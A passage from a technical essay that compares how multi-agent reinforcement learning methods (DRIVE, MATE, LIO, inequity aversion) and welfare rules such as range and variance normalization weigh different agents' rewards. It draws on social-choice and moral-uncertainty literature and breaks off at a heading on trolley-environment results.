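LIO learns the size of its incentives by trial and error, so nobody has to state an exchange rate in advance. With a high enough cap, it could in principle find the right incentive for a recipient with rewards on any scale. However, the size of that incentive shows only how large a number changes the recipient's choice. It is not evidence that the recipient gains as much as the giver loses. The giver's policy doesn't account for that loss either, because Yang and colleagues penalize only the network that sets the incentives.

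Phan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of MATE, which is that its tokens create new reward instead of moving it from one agent to another. In the prisoner's dilemma with x = 1, two cooperators each learn from a reward of 1, although the game gives them −1 each. A welfare score therefore has to leave out the tokens, as theirs does.

### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues designed Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE) to remove the fixed numbers on which the other methods depend. When an agent's reward and prospects are at least as good as it had estimated, it sends its latest reward to its neighbors as a request. Each neighbor answers with a difference:

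Δ = neighbor's average reward so far in this round of training − requester's latest reward

The requester adds the lowest answer it receives to its own reward, and each neighbor subtracts the lowest answer it gave from its own. An agent doing much better than a neighbor therefore transfers the difference to that neighbor.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector sends its reward, T, and the cooperator, whose average is S, answers S − T. The defector's reward becomes T + (S − T) = S, and the cooperator's becomes S − (S − T) = T, so the exchange swaps the temptation and sucker payoffs. When both agents do the same thing, their rewards are equal, so the differences are zero and R and P don't change. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets −1 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting,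 so cooperating is better in both cases.

This depends on agents participating honestly. A defector that sends no request keeps T, and its victim gets S. Altmann and colleagues also acknowledge that false answers could lead to unjustified penalties.

The experiments compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO, inequity aversion and naive learners, which use only their own rewards, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in both Coin games and in Harvest. The experiments then changed all agents' rewards identically during training, following four schedules.

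| Schedule | Reward u in epoch m | Effect over 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | u(1 + 0.001m) | Grows to 5 times the original |
| Exponential decay | u × e^(−0.001m) | Shrinks to about 2% of the original |
| Steps | u(⌊0.001m⌋ + 10) | Starts at 10 times the original and gains 1 every 1,000 epochs |
| Damped cosine | 0.001 + u(1 − m/4000)cos²(0.002m) | Swings down to almost zero and back, and fades out |

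The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE. The fourth caused brief dips when rewards were close to zero and the dilemma nearly disappeared, but DRIVE quickly recovered. MATE, with its token still at 1, maintained cooperation only under the linear increase in Harvest. Otherwise its cooperation fell significantly, in some cases below that of naive learners, and it didn't recover from the dips. LIO maintained its performance in Coin with four agents but deteriorated in the other games.

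Inequity aversion never outperformed naive learning in either Coin game. The study set β to 0.05, which was too low to deter defection. That takes a β above 1/3 in this prisoner's dilemma and, by the study's own estimate of the payoffs, above 1/2 in two-agent Coin. Units are not the main explanation, because multiplying all agents' rewards by the same factor and adding the same constant changes the penalized rewards in the same way.

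### When only one agent's rewards change

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE's incentives are preserved when rewards change from u to cu + b with positive c. The values of c and b can differ from epoch to epoch but must be the same for all agents. The proof requires this so that b cancels from the difference between two agents' rewards and c factors out. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes homogeneous agents.

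Suppose that only agent 2's rewards are multiplied by a positive number k. Under mutual defection, the agents then get −2 and −2k. Once their estimates have settled, each does exactly as well as expected, which is enough for both to send requests. Agent 2 answers agent 1 with −2k + 2, and agent 1 answers agent 2 with −2 + 2k. Agent 1's reward becomes

−2 + (2 − 2k) − (2k − 2) = 2 − 4k

If agent 1 cooperates while agent 2 defects, we assume, as the paper does, that only the defector sends a request. Agent 2's reward is 0 for any k, so agent 1 answers −3 and ends up with −3 + 3 = 0. The table shows agent 1's reward after the exchange in all four cases.

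| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | k = 1 | k = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 − 2k | **−1** | **0.5** |
| Defects | Cooperates | −3k | −3 | −0.75 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 − 4k | −2 | **1** |

If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 2 − 4k by defecting, so cooperation is no longer dominant when k is below 1/2. Shrinking agent 2's numbers makes its prison terms look mild, so under mutual defection the exchange compensates agent 1 as if agent 2 had exploited it. Agent 1 loses 2 from mutual defection but receives 4 − 4k in compensation, which leaves it with 2 − 4k.

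The damage is limited because mutual cooperation remains the only equilibrium for k below 1/2. In that range, agent 2 still does better to cooperate whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1's best response to cooperation is still to cooperate. The risk is that during learning, agent 2 may still be defecting, and agent 1 then gets a higher reward by defecting as well. The result also depends on both agents sending requests under mutual defection. If only one did, agent 1 would get −2k there, and cooperating would remain better for every k.

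Adding a different constant to each agent's rewards has the same effect as scaling them differently. If five years are added to one prisoner's sentences, DRIVE gives that prisoner 3 for defecting against a defector and 0 for cooperating. The experiments standardize each agent's returns before updating its policy, but this can't correct the comparison because the agents have already exchanged differences in their original units.

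### The comparisons each method needs

Sen's classes describe changes that don't affect a welfare function's ranking. The equivalent test for a training method is whether a change to the agents' rewards leaves their incentives unchanged. The table assumes that episodes have a fixed length and that a is positive.

| Method | Harmless changes to agent i's rewards | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
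| Inequity aversion | au + b | Levels and differences |
| DRIVE | au + b | Levels and differences |
| MATE, if the token changes with a | au + bᵢ | Differences |
| MATE, with a fixed token | u + bᵢ | Differences, in a unit of fixed size |
| LIO, if the cap changes with a | au + bᵢ | Differences |
| Gini score (positive returns) | au | Ratios of returns |

None of these methods tolerates a different reward scale for each agent. They differ in which other changes they tolerate, and DRIVE's advantage over MATE in the experiments depends on the kind of change Altmann and colleagues tested. If they had added a different constant to each agent's rewards, MATE should in theory have done better. The prisoner with the earlier conviction would still lose one year by cooperating instead of defecting against a defector, and still gain one by defecting against a cooperator, so a token of 1 would still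 be just enough.

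## Rescaling each agent's returns to run from zero to one

When nobody can say how one agent's units compare with another's, a designer can still put all agents on the same scale by convention. Range normalization gives each agent's worst feasible joint policy a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. If agent i's expected return under joint policy π is Uᵢ(π), its normalized return is

(Uᵢ(π) − min Uᵢ) / (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ)

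with the minimum and maximum taken over all feasible joint policies. An added constant cancels in both subtractions and a positive scale factor cancels in the division, so the result depends only on the agent's preferences. Relative utilitarianism adds up these normalized returns. It is the same welfare function that followed earlier from treating a shift of probability from Low to High as equally valuable to every agent.

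The sums for X, Y and Z are again 1, 1.35 and 1, so Y has the highest sum. Multiplying B's rewards by 10 does not change these sums, because Y is then worth 30/40 to B, which still equals 3/4.

### Finding each agent's best and worst policy

To use the formula, the designer must solve two optimization problems per agent before optimizing welfare. For agent A, the designer has to find the joint policy that gives A the highest return and the one that gives A the lowest. In both problems, the designer controls all the agents, including A and B.

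In small environments, an agent's lowest and highest expected returns are straightforward to find with linear programming. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. These frequencies must satisfy linear constraints, and an agent's expected return is a linear function of them. If an agent's lowest and highest returns are equal, the formula would divide by zero. Alamdari and colleagues leave such agents out because these agents are indifferent between all policies.

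In larger environments the designer has to estimate each agent's highest and lowest returns by training, and errors in these estimates change the agents' weights. If the search for B's best policy gets stuck at Y, B's range appears to be 3 instead of 4, so each unit of B's return counts a third more than it should. An agent whose best policy is hard to learn therefore gains influence.

Another procedure rescales each agent's single-step rewards to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest rewards the agent received over many recorded steps. This takes less work, but it doesn't equalize the ranges of returns, which also depend on how often an agent can earn its high rewards. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, and A can earn its highest reward at every step but B only once per episode. After the rescaling, undiscounted returns run from 0 to 100 for A and from 0 to 1 for B, so the gap between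 A's best and worst policies counts 100 times as much in the sum as the gap between B's.

The extremes in a dataset also depend on which policies collected it. If B's rewards can reach 10 but the recorded policies never earned more than 2, B's rescaled rewards will reach 5 once it learns to earn 10. Subtracting the lowest reward at every step can also change an agent's own ranking of policies when episodes differ in length, as in the maze example.

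### Adding a policy that nobody would choose

Suppose a fourth policy, W, becomes available, with returns of −20 for A and 3 for B. W is much worse than Y for A and no better for B. The table shows the normalized returns before and after W is added.

| Joint policy | Returns | A, without W | B, without W | Sum | A, with W | B, with W | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
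| Y | (6, 3) | 0.6 | 0.75 | **1.35** | 0.867 | 0.75 | 1.617 |
| Z | (0, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | **1.667** |
| W | (−20, 3) | | | | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Z now wins, although W comes last and nothing about X, Y or Z has changed. W stretches A's range from 10 to 30, so each unit of A's return counts a third as much as before. Relative utilitarianism treats one unit of B's return as worth A's range divided by B's range in units of A's return. W raises that ratio from 10/4 = 2.5 to 30/4 = 7.5. Y has the largest weighted sum only when the ratio is between 4/3 and 6. Z wins when the ratio is above 6, which happens when the worst policy for A gives it less than −14.

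Arrow had this weakness in mind in 1951 when he called the sum of 0–1 utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" (noted in Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024, *Quantifying Inefficiency*).

The problem is more serious for learning agents than for a committee with a short list of proposals, because the feasible set contains every joint policy, however destructive. In the version of Harvest where a fine subtracts 50 from its target's reward, an agent's return is lowest when the others fine it as often as they can. If the rules allowed fines against only one agent, that agent's range would be so large that each apple, worth 1, would barely change its rescaled return.

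W also creates an incentive for B's owner, who prefers Z, to give B an action that badly harms A. The action would move the group's choice from Y to Z even if B never used it.

### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

The axioms for relative utilitarianism make clear how much of Arrow's independence condition it gives up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from agents and a group that all rank lotteries by expected utility. Their main conditions are:

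- Anonymity: exchanging the agents' preferences leaves the group's ranking unchanged.
- Monotonicity, in a very weak form: roughly, an agent's preference for an option should not count against that option.
- Continuity: in a technical sense, small changes in the agents' preferences should not cause jumps in the group's.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: the ranking of the other options does not depend on how the agents value redundant ones.

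An option is redundant if a single lottery over the remaining options is as good for every agent. A policy with returns of (5, 2) is redundant alongside X, Y and Z, since a coin toss between X and Z gives both agents the same expected returns. If its returns changed to (8, 1.5), it would still be redundant, because a coin toss between X and Y matches those. The axiom requires the ranking of X, Y and Z to stay the same after this change. Range normalization meets this requirement because no lottery can be better or worse for an agent than every option in it, so a redundant policy never extends anyone's range. W is not redundant, because no lottery over the other three gives A a return of −20, so the axiom lets W affect the ranking.

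Arrow's condition would also exclude the influence of W, but it would rule out considering how strongly each agent prefers one policy to another. Dhillon and Mertens say their weaker condition mainly removes that restriction. They open by quoting an argument that it must be removed because, if evidence about strength of preference can only come from an agent's choices, it must involve comparisons with other options.

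Relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the ordinary sense. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give an example with three options. One agent's utilities are (1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and the other's are (0, 0.5 − 0.5ε, 1), so the sums are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. The middle option is strictly best for every positive ε, but at ε = 0 all three tie. Dhillon and Mertens therefore use a more complicated continuity condition. Without it, their other axioms would let an agent's weight depend on how many other agents share its preferences.

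Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, tried to avoid continuity by applying the Pareto condition to groups. Under this condition, if the agents are split into two groups, and one group as a whole prefers p to q while the other doesn't prefer q to p, then everyone together should prefer p. The argument appeared in a journal in 1998, and Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, found a counterexample to its theorem about this condition. They don't know whether the main result can be repaired.

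Börgers and Choo give a simpler characterization of relative utilitarianism. They consider how much of one agent's chance of getting its best option instead of its worst the group would give up to increase another agent's chance by a given amount. Under relative utilitarianism this exchange rate is always 1, so a loss of ten percentage points for one agent offsets a gain of ten for another. They show that three axioms, together with the Pareto condition, force this result. Separability makes the rate between two agents depend only on those two agents' preferences, which rules out extra weight for someone whose preferences are unusual. Invariance keeps the rate the same when only redundant options change, which, on the set of possible preferences they use, rules out giving less weight to people with "bad taste". Anonymity then makes the weights equal. The proof needs at least three agents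 and more than six times as many options as agents. Börgers and Choo say they are describing what a planner's choices would reveal, not recommending the axioms.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, need no comparisons between different sets of preferences. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions and require that for each agent there are two lotteries between which only that agent has a preference. They measure how strongly an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q by the difference in the agent's normalized returns. Their impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent between p and q when two agents have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

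Without W, A's preference for X over Z has strength 1, and so does B's for Z over X, so the group must rank X and Z equally. Earlier, a designer's judgment that X and Z were equally good led to a weight of 2.5 on B's returns. Here that judgment follows from the axiom. But the axiom uses normalized returns to measure strength, so it assumes much of what it helps to prove. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment and don't claim that their theorem is a compelling case for relative utilitarianism. They also concede that adding an option that is best for one person can reverse the group's ranking of two others. For instance, a policy with returns of (40, 0) would shrink A's other normalized gains and put Z above Y, by 1 to 0.9.

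Treating agents alike does not by itself require a range from 0 to 1. In Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*|

Without independence of redundant alternatives, one permitted alternative lets each agent's scores run from 0 to the number of levels the agent distinguishes among the options. With W available, A distinguishes four levels and B three, because B is indifferent between Y and W. The sums for Y and Z are then about 5.72 and 5.67, so Y wins. Independence of redundant alternatives excludes this rule because changing a redundant option can add a level.

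### Equal influence and exaggerated reports

The axioms don't explain why a designer should want equal ranges. Aziz (2019) collects the usual reasons in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Much of the work he discusses makes each agent's utilities add up to 1 instead of setting the highest to 1, but most of the reasons apply to both. One reason is that normalizing gives voters equal say, because a voter who has a total of 1 to spread over the options has something like one vote.

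Normalization also prevents agents from gaining by scaling up their reported utilities. If a rule allocates items by maximizing the plain sum of reported utilities, an agent that reports the highest value for every item gets them all. With normalization, B's owner gains nothing by reporting (0, 30, 40) instead of (0, 3, 4).

Rescaling does not remove the gains from other false reports. With W available, the group chooses Z and A gets 0. If A's owner claimed that W would give A −10 instead of −20, A's range would shrink to 20, the sums for Y and Z would be 1.55 and 1.5, and the group would choose Y, which gives A 6. A plain sum rewards owners who overstate their agents' returns, while here A's owner gains by understating A's loss from W, which the group doesn't choose under either report.

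Aziz adds an argument that doesn't depend on comparing agents. Suppose a policy achieves a fraction α of the highest possible normalized sum. Then no feasible policy can multiply every agent's normalized return by more than 1/α, because its sum would exceed the maximum. For instance, the policy with returns of (5, 2) has a normalized sum of 1 when X, Y and Z are the alternatives, which is 74% of Y's 1.35. So no alternative can raise both agents' gains over their worst policies by more than 35%. Y raises them by 20% and 50%. The bound still holds if someone rescales either agent's gains. This is a good reason to use normalized sums as a test for waste, but it doesn't help in choosing between X, Y and Z, none of which can be improved for one agent without a loss to the other.

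Equal ranges also don't guarantee agents equal influence over the choice among serious candidate policies. Once W is available, the rescaled returns of X and Z differ by 1 for B but only by a third for A, because the other two-thirds of A's range separates W from the worse of the two.

### Agents with little at stake

Normalization can also distort a comparison that was already sound. Suppose that an apple is worth 1 to every agent, but one agent can reach at most 5 apples per episode and another can reach 50. If each agent's worst return is 0, then after rescaling, one apple for the first agent counts as much as ten for the second. A designer who wants the largest total harvest would do better to add up the raw returns.

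Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, work through a similar conflict with money. A monopolist with no production costs sells to students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35, and their consumer surpluses (what they were willing to pay minus what they paid) are $10,000 and $61,250. If it must charge one price, everyone pays $30, and the surpluses are $2,500 and $80,000. The single price raises the total surplus by $11,250. At a price of zero, the surpluses would reach their maximums of $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. Dividing by these maximums puts each group's surplus on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the students' loss of $7,500 under the single price is a fall from 0.25 to 0.06, while the adults' gain of $18,750 is a rise from 0.25 to only 0.33. With equally many people in each group,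 normalized welfare is therefore higher under separate prices.

Peitler and Schlag defend this result. The adults could pay the students enough to make both groups better off under the single price, but they usually don't, and the lower weight on the adults' dollars makes up for that. This is a reasonable view of fairness between consumers, but it has less force for two robots with the same owner, who doesn't mind which of them earns the money.

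Karni and Weymark offer a more general reply. They accept that, like Robbins's convention, their method treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. A defender can add that the objection presupposes a common unit. To know that one agent has less at stake than another, we must already be able to compare their stakes, as we can with apples. In that case we should use the comparison and not normalize. If we can't compare them, nobody can show that equal ranges give either agent too much weight. I find this reply convincing as a defense of normalization as a fallback, but it also leaves equal ranges without positive support

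, since nobody could show that unequal ranges were wrong either.

### Which policies should set the range

Peitler and Schlag separate two requirements that Arrow's framework combines. The first is that how the agents value infeasible options must not affect the ranking of feasible ones. The second is that removing an option from the feasible set must not change the ranking of the rest. Normalizing over the feasible set meets the first requirement, but the ranking can change when the feasible set does, as it did when W became available. Normalizing over every conceivable option meets the second, but W then affects the choice between Y and Z even in environments where the agents could never carry it out. Peitler and Schlag prove that each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms, provided that there are at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n agents.

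Peitler and Schlag use Pearce's kindergarten example to argue that normalization should take in more than the feasible options. Four healthy children each get 1,001 toys under option x, but a fifth child dies, while under option y the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth lives. If these are the only options considered, normalization gives each child a gap of 1 between x and y, so x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add four imaginary options, in each of which a different healthy child dies. On a scale that includes the child's own death, each healthy child's preference for the extra toy almost vanishes, and y wins. A wide reference set can therefore answer the complaint that normalization counts trivial stakes as much as vital ones.

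Dhillon and Mertens also favored a wide set that includes each person's best and worst options in a "universal" set. For people, death may be a natural lower limit. Reward functions have no such common limit, and the worst conceivable return depends on penalties that a designer may have chosen carelessly. A wider set makes it more likely that something like W determines the weights.

Gonczarowski and Segev instead measure each agent's range over the Pareto frontier, the set of policies and lotteries for which no alternative helps one agent without harming another. W is not on the frontier, so A's range stays at 10 and Y still wins. A's normalized return from W is −2. With two agents, A's lowest return on the frontier is the best A can get when B gets its maximum, but with more agents the lowest returns are harder to find.

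This excludes only extreme policies that are bad for everyone or useless to everyone. If W gave B 4.1 instead of 3, it would be B's best policy and belong to the frontier. A's range would again be 30, and Z would beat Y by 1.64 to 1.60. A gain of 0.1 to B would be enough to bring back the reversal. Dividing by the standard deviation over many policies would reduce but not remove the influence of a single extreme policy. Using the frontier also does not help Pearce's fifth child. When only x and y are available, neither is better for everyone, so both are on the frontier and x wins by 4 to 1 again.

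## Rescaling each agent's returns by their variance

Variance normalization divides each agent's returns by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and then adds the results across agents. Each agent's weight therefore depends on its returns under every policy, whereas range normalization uses only the best and worst policies. As with range normalization, changing the scale or offset of an agent's returns doesn't change how policies are ranked.

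Over X, Y and Z, the standard deviation is 4.11 for A's returns and 1.70 for B's. Dividing each agent's returns by their standard deviation and adding the results gives 2.43 for X, 3.22 for Y and 2.35 for Z, so Y has the highest total. One unit of B's return counts as much as 4.11/1.70 = 2.42 units of A's, close to the 2.5 units under range normalization.

### The principle of equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defend this method for adding up different people's utilities and for deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is correct. In the second case, each theory has its own scale for valuing the options, much as each agent has its own scale of returns for joint policies. A theory's weight is the person's credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true.

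The argument starts from the principle that theories with equal credence, or people with equal claims, should have equal influence over decisions. Matching two scales at a convenient point can badly violate this principle. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If someone matches the two scales at worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every choice that affects the size of a population of billions, even if the person finds average utilitarianism far more credible. Matching the scales at an enormous population has the opposite effect.

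One objection to giving theories equal say is that nobody can be unfair to a theory. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) accept this objection when equal say is used to discover how theories really compare. They defend the principle only for cases where there is no fact about how the theories compare and the person still has to decide. As with range normalization, the principle has more force for agents that represent different people than for robots with a single owner.

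Next, we must choose which statistic to equalize. Some choices give different weights to agents whose returns are mirror images. Suppose that one agent gets 10 from nine policies and 0 from a tenth, while another gets 0 from nine and 10 from the tenth. Their means are 9 and 1. Equalizing the gap between the best policy and the mean would give the first agent nine times the weight of the second, and equalizing the gap between the mean and the worst policy would do the reverse. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to favor either agent. Both have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so range and variance normalization give them equal weight.

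Their argument against range normalization concerns policies between the best and the worst. Imagine someone with 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. The first theory divides options into permitted and forbidden, with little variation within each group, so under it even an ordinary lie is about as bad as anything can be. Range normalization therefore treats that lie as about as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, and the person must refuse to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their family.

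Variance normalization gives an agent less weight when its returns split into two groups, because they are so spread out. For example, if one agent gets 0 from half of 100 policies and 1 from the other half, its standard deviation is 0.5. If another gets 0 from one policy, 1 from another and 0.5 from the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.07. Each unit of the second agent's return then counts about seven times as much. This gives the second agent some influence over ordinary choices, but in a choice between its two extreme policies, its preference outweighs the first agent's by about seven to one.

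### Two arguments for variance

MacAskill and colleagues also make equal say precise in two ways. The first measures influence as distance from indifference, because an agent with the same return under every policy has no influence on a sum. A's returns from X, Y and Z are a point in three-dimensional space, (10, 6, 0). The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (5.33, 5.33, 5.33), and the distance between the two is

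√(4.67² + 0.67² + 5.33²) = 7.12

or √3 times A's standard deviation. B's distance is 2.94, which is √3 times B's. Giving the agents equal distances therefore means giving them equal standard deviations.

This argument depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each axis, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. If it is the largest difference along any axis, the argument supports range normalization. MacAskill and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously right, though it has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike.

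The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote changes the result. Suppose we give an agent a tiny amount of extra weight while knowing nothing about what the others want. The extra weight can change the result only if two policies are nearly tied for first place. The chance that it does so is proportional to the gap between the agent's returns from those two policies. Equalizing this chance across agents would mean equalizing the average gap in returns between pairs of policies.

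But agents care about how much they gain as well as how often they get their way. An agent's expected gain is its chance of changing the group's choice times the gap between its returns from the two options. That chance is itself proportional to the gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between pairs of options is twice the variance, which leads back to variance normalization. MacAskill and colleagues require the gain to be measured in the same normalized unit that the group uses to choose.

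The second argument is more convincing because it explains why influence is worth having. However, it shows that rescaling by variance gives agents equal influence only when we have no reason to think any option is more likely than another to be popular. A designer who knows all the returns in an environment can tell which options are popular. Agents with equal influence on average across hypothetical groups can have very unequal influence in their actual group. Leicht (2023) also claims equal say for a different rule, under which each theory distributes a fixed total among the options.

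### Armstrong's doubts and his alternatives

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the same project, was less sure. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that the work failed in a sense, because no method was clearly better than the others in every way. He normalizes over all the deterministic policies an agent could follow, and he found that range normalization, the simplest method, has the best formal properties. It treats mirror images alike and, unlike variance normalization, doesn't change when a copy of an existing policy is added.

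Rescaling by variance also lets irrelevant information change an agent's weight. Suppose that an episode is equally likely to start in either of two rooms. A cares only about what the group does in the first room, B cares only about the second, and their expected returns are equally spread out across policies. Then suppose that the second room can be red or blue with equal probability, and that the color makes no difference to anyone. A policy can specify one action for red and another for blue. Many policies give B a high return in one color and a low return in the other, so their expected returns lie closer to the mean. B's standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, and its weight rises by 41%. With 100 equally likely colors, B's weight would be ten times its original value. The best, worst and average expected returns stay the same, so methods that use only these are unaffected. This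 sensitivity to irrelevant detail is a serious problem for learning agents that see detailed images.

Armstrong prefers to equalize the gap between the best policy and the mean. He regards the mean as the result of acting at random, and an agent's whole job as moving from there to the best result. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he interprets the range as what an agent would pay to take control from an enemy intent on the worst outcome. He doubts that this worst case should matter and worries that counting it invites extortion. His preferred method fails the mirror-image test, and adding copies of a policy still changes the mean.

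*Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the random policy with a random dictator, a lottery that picks an agent at random and follows its favorite policy. An agent's weight is 1 divided by the gap between its best return and its expected return from this lottery. For A and B, the lottery is a coin toss between X and Z. The expected returns are 5 for A and 2 for B, and the gaps are also 5 and 2.

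The table shows, for each method, how many units of A's return one unit of B's return is worth before and after adding W, the policy with returns of (−20, 3). Y has the highest total when this number is between 4/3 and 6, and Z has the highest total when it is above 6.

| What the method equalizes | B's weight without W | B's weight with W |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.42 | 7.69 |
| Range | 2.50 | 7.50 |
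| Average gap between pairs of policies | 2.50 | 8.00 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.50 | 9.00 |
| Gap between best and mean | 2.80 | 7.33 |
| Gap between mean and worst | 2.29 | 7.60 |
| Gap between best and random dictator | 2.50 | **2.50** |

Every method picks Y at first, and all but the last switch to Z when W is added, as range normalization did. With W, the standard deviations are 11.53 and 1.50, and the variance-normalized totals for X, Y, Z and W are 0.87, 2.52, 2.67 and 0.27. Adding W doesn't affect the random dictator because W is nobody's favorite, but this protection would fail if W gave B 4.1, as would the Pareto frontier's.

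Armstrong points out another drawback: the random dictator favors majorities twice. Suppose that nine of ten agents want one policy, the tenth wants another, and each values its favorite at 1 and the other at 0. The lottery gives 0.9 to each of the nine and 0.1 to the tenth, so they fall short of their best outcomes by 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing by these gaps gives each member of the majority nine times the weight of the tenth agent. Together the nine outweigh it by 81 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 that equal weights would give.

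### How to count policies

A standard deviation depends on how often each value occurs. Many copies of Z in the feasible set would raise the weight on B's return, relative to A's, from 2.42 toward 2.83, and many copies of X would lower it toward 2.15. If X, Y and Z are the only policies, copies can't change the choice, because the weight always stays between 4/3 and 6. But when W is also available, Z wins if each of the four policies counts once, and Y wins if X comes in six versions that don't differ in either agent's return.

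*Moral Uncertainty* deals with copies by giving each option a size, called its measure. Splitting an option into two versions also splits its size, so the variance stays the same. Measure also gives variance an advantage over range, because a policy's influence can be proportional to its size. If X, Y and Z share the rest equally, W changes the choice only if its size is at least about 14% of the total, whereas under range normalization it would change the choice however small it was.

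Someone still has to choose each option's size. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the probability that a person would assign to each option before having any evidence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that such probabilities are irrelevant to what someone should do now, and that the fix works when an option splits in two but not when a new duplicate becomes available, since the original keeps its size. A designer could merge policies that give every agent identical returns, but two policies whose returns differ by 0.001 would still count separately.

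Giving every deterministic policy equal weight avoids these judgments but works poorly. In Clean Up, most such policies would make the agents wander erratically and eat few apples, so the standard deviation would mainly reflect differences between incompetent policies that nobody is considering.

### Single choices, whole policies and sampled episodes

A designer could also normalize separately for each choice the agents face. With only two options, any such method gives every agent the same gap between the options, so the result is a majority vote. Choices between pairs of options can then form a cycle, as in the earlier example. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to normalize across all the choices that could arise. This also gives an agent more influence when it has more at stake, which would help address the complaint that range normalization inflates trivial interests.

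Gustafsson describes another failure of normalizing each choice separately. Someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. If it favors the first theory, they will choose between options that the theories rate (5, 1) and (4, 4). If it favors the second, they will choose between (1, 5) and (4, 4). Normalization makes the gap between the options the same size for both theories, so in either case the person follows the theory with 60% credence and picks the lopsided option. According to each theory, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing (4, 4) would yield 4.

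Normalizing over whole plans avoids this loss. Gustafsson objects that a choice then depends on options that are no longer available, and that the start of the plan has no special status. The objection is weaker for artificial agents whose designer fixes their policy before they act, because the start is then special.

The spread of returns across recorded episodes takes no extra work to collect, but it measures luck if the episodes all come from one joint policy. Suppose that the agents follow Y, that A's return is 5 or 7 with equal probability, and that B's is 0 or 6 with equal probability. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1 and 3, makes a unit of B's return count a third as much as a unit of A's, and X then has the highest total. B loses influence because its rewards are unpredictable, even though the expected returns of all three policies are the same as before. Statistics from training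 batches have the further problem that they change as the agents learn.

### Variance voting between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, take the variance over actions and average it over the states that the agent visits. Their parties are moral theories inside a single agent, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the compromise policy. With k actions, and with μᵢ(s) as the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over them, the variance is

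σᵢ² = average over visited states s of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest score

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because σᵢ is the same in all states, a theory has more influence where the choice of action matters more to it.

The Variance-SARSA algorithm learns these values with one neural network per theory and estimates the variances with further networks. After each step, it moves Qᵢ(s, a) toward the reward just received plus the value of the action that the compromise policy takes next. Q-learning, a standard method, would instead use the value of the action that theory i ranks highest, as if theory i alone would determine later actions. In one test, the agent could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it, but first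 had to lie to the man's guard. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push, a result that neither theory recommended. Variance-SARSA avoided this except for rare training errors.

Averaging over visited states makes the weights depend on the policy, which depends on the weights. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which the policy never settles. Two theories have equal credence but favor different first actions, and each action leads to a state that raises the variance of the theory that favors it. Taking either action therefore lowers that theory's weight, so the policy switches to the other action, and the same thing happens. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, but Variance-SARSA learns only deterministic policies.

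Counting actions also brings back the problem of copies. In these grid environments, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so an agent in a corner has two identical ways to stand still. With several agents, the method would have to average over all joint actions, and five agents with four moves each have 1,024 joint actions.

### Results in the trolley environments

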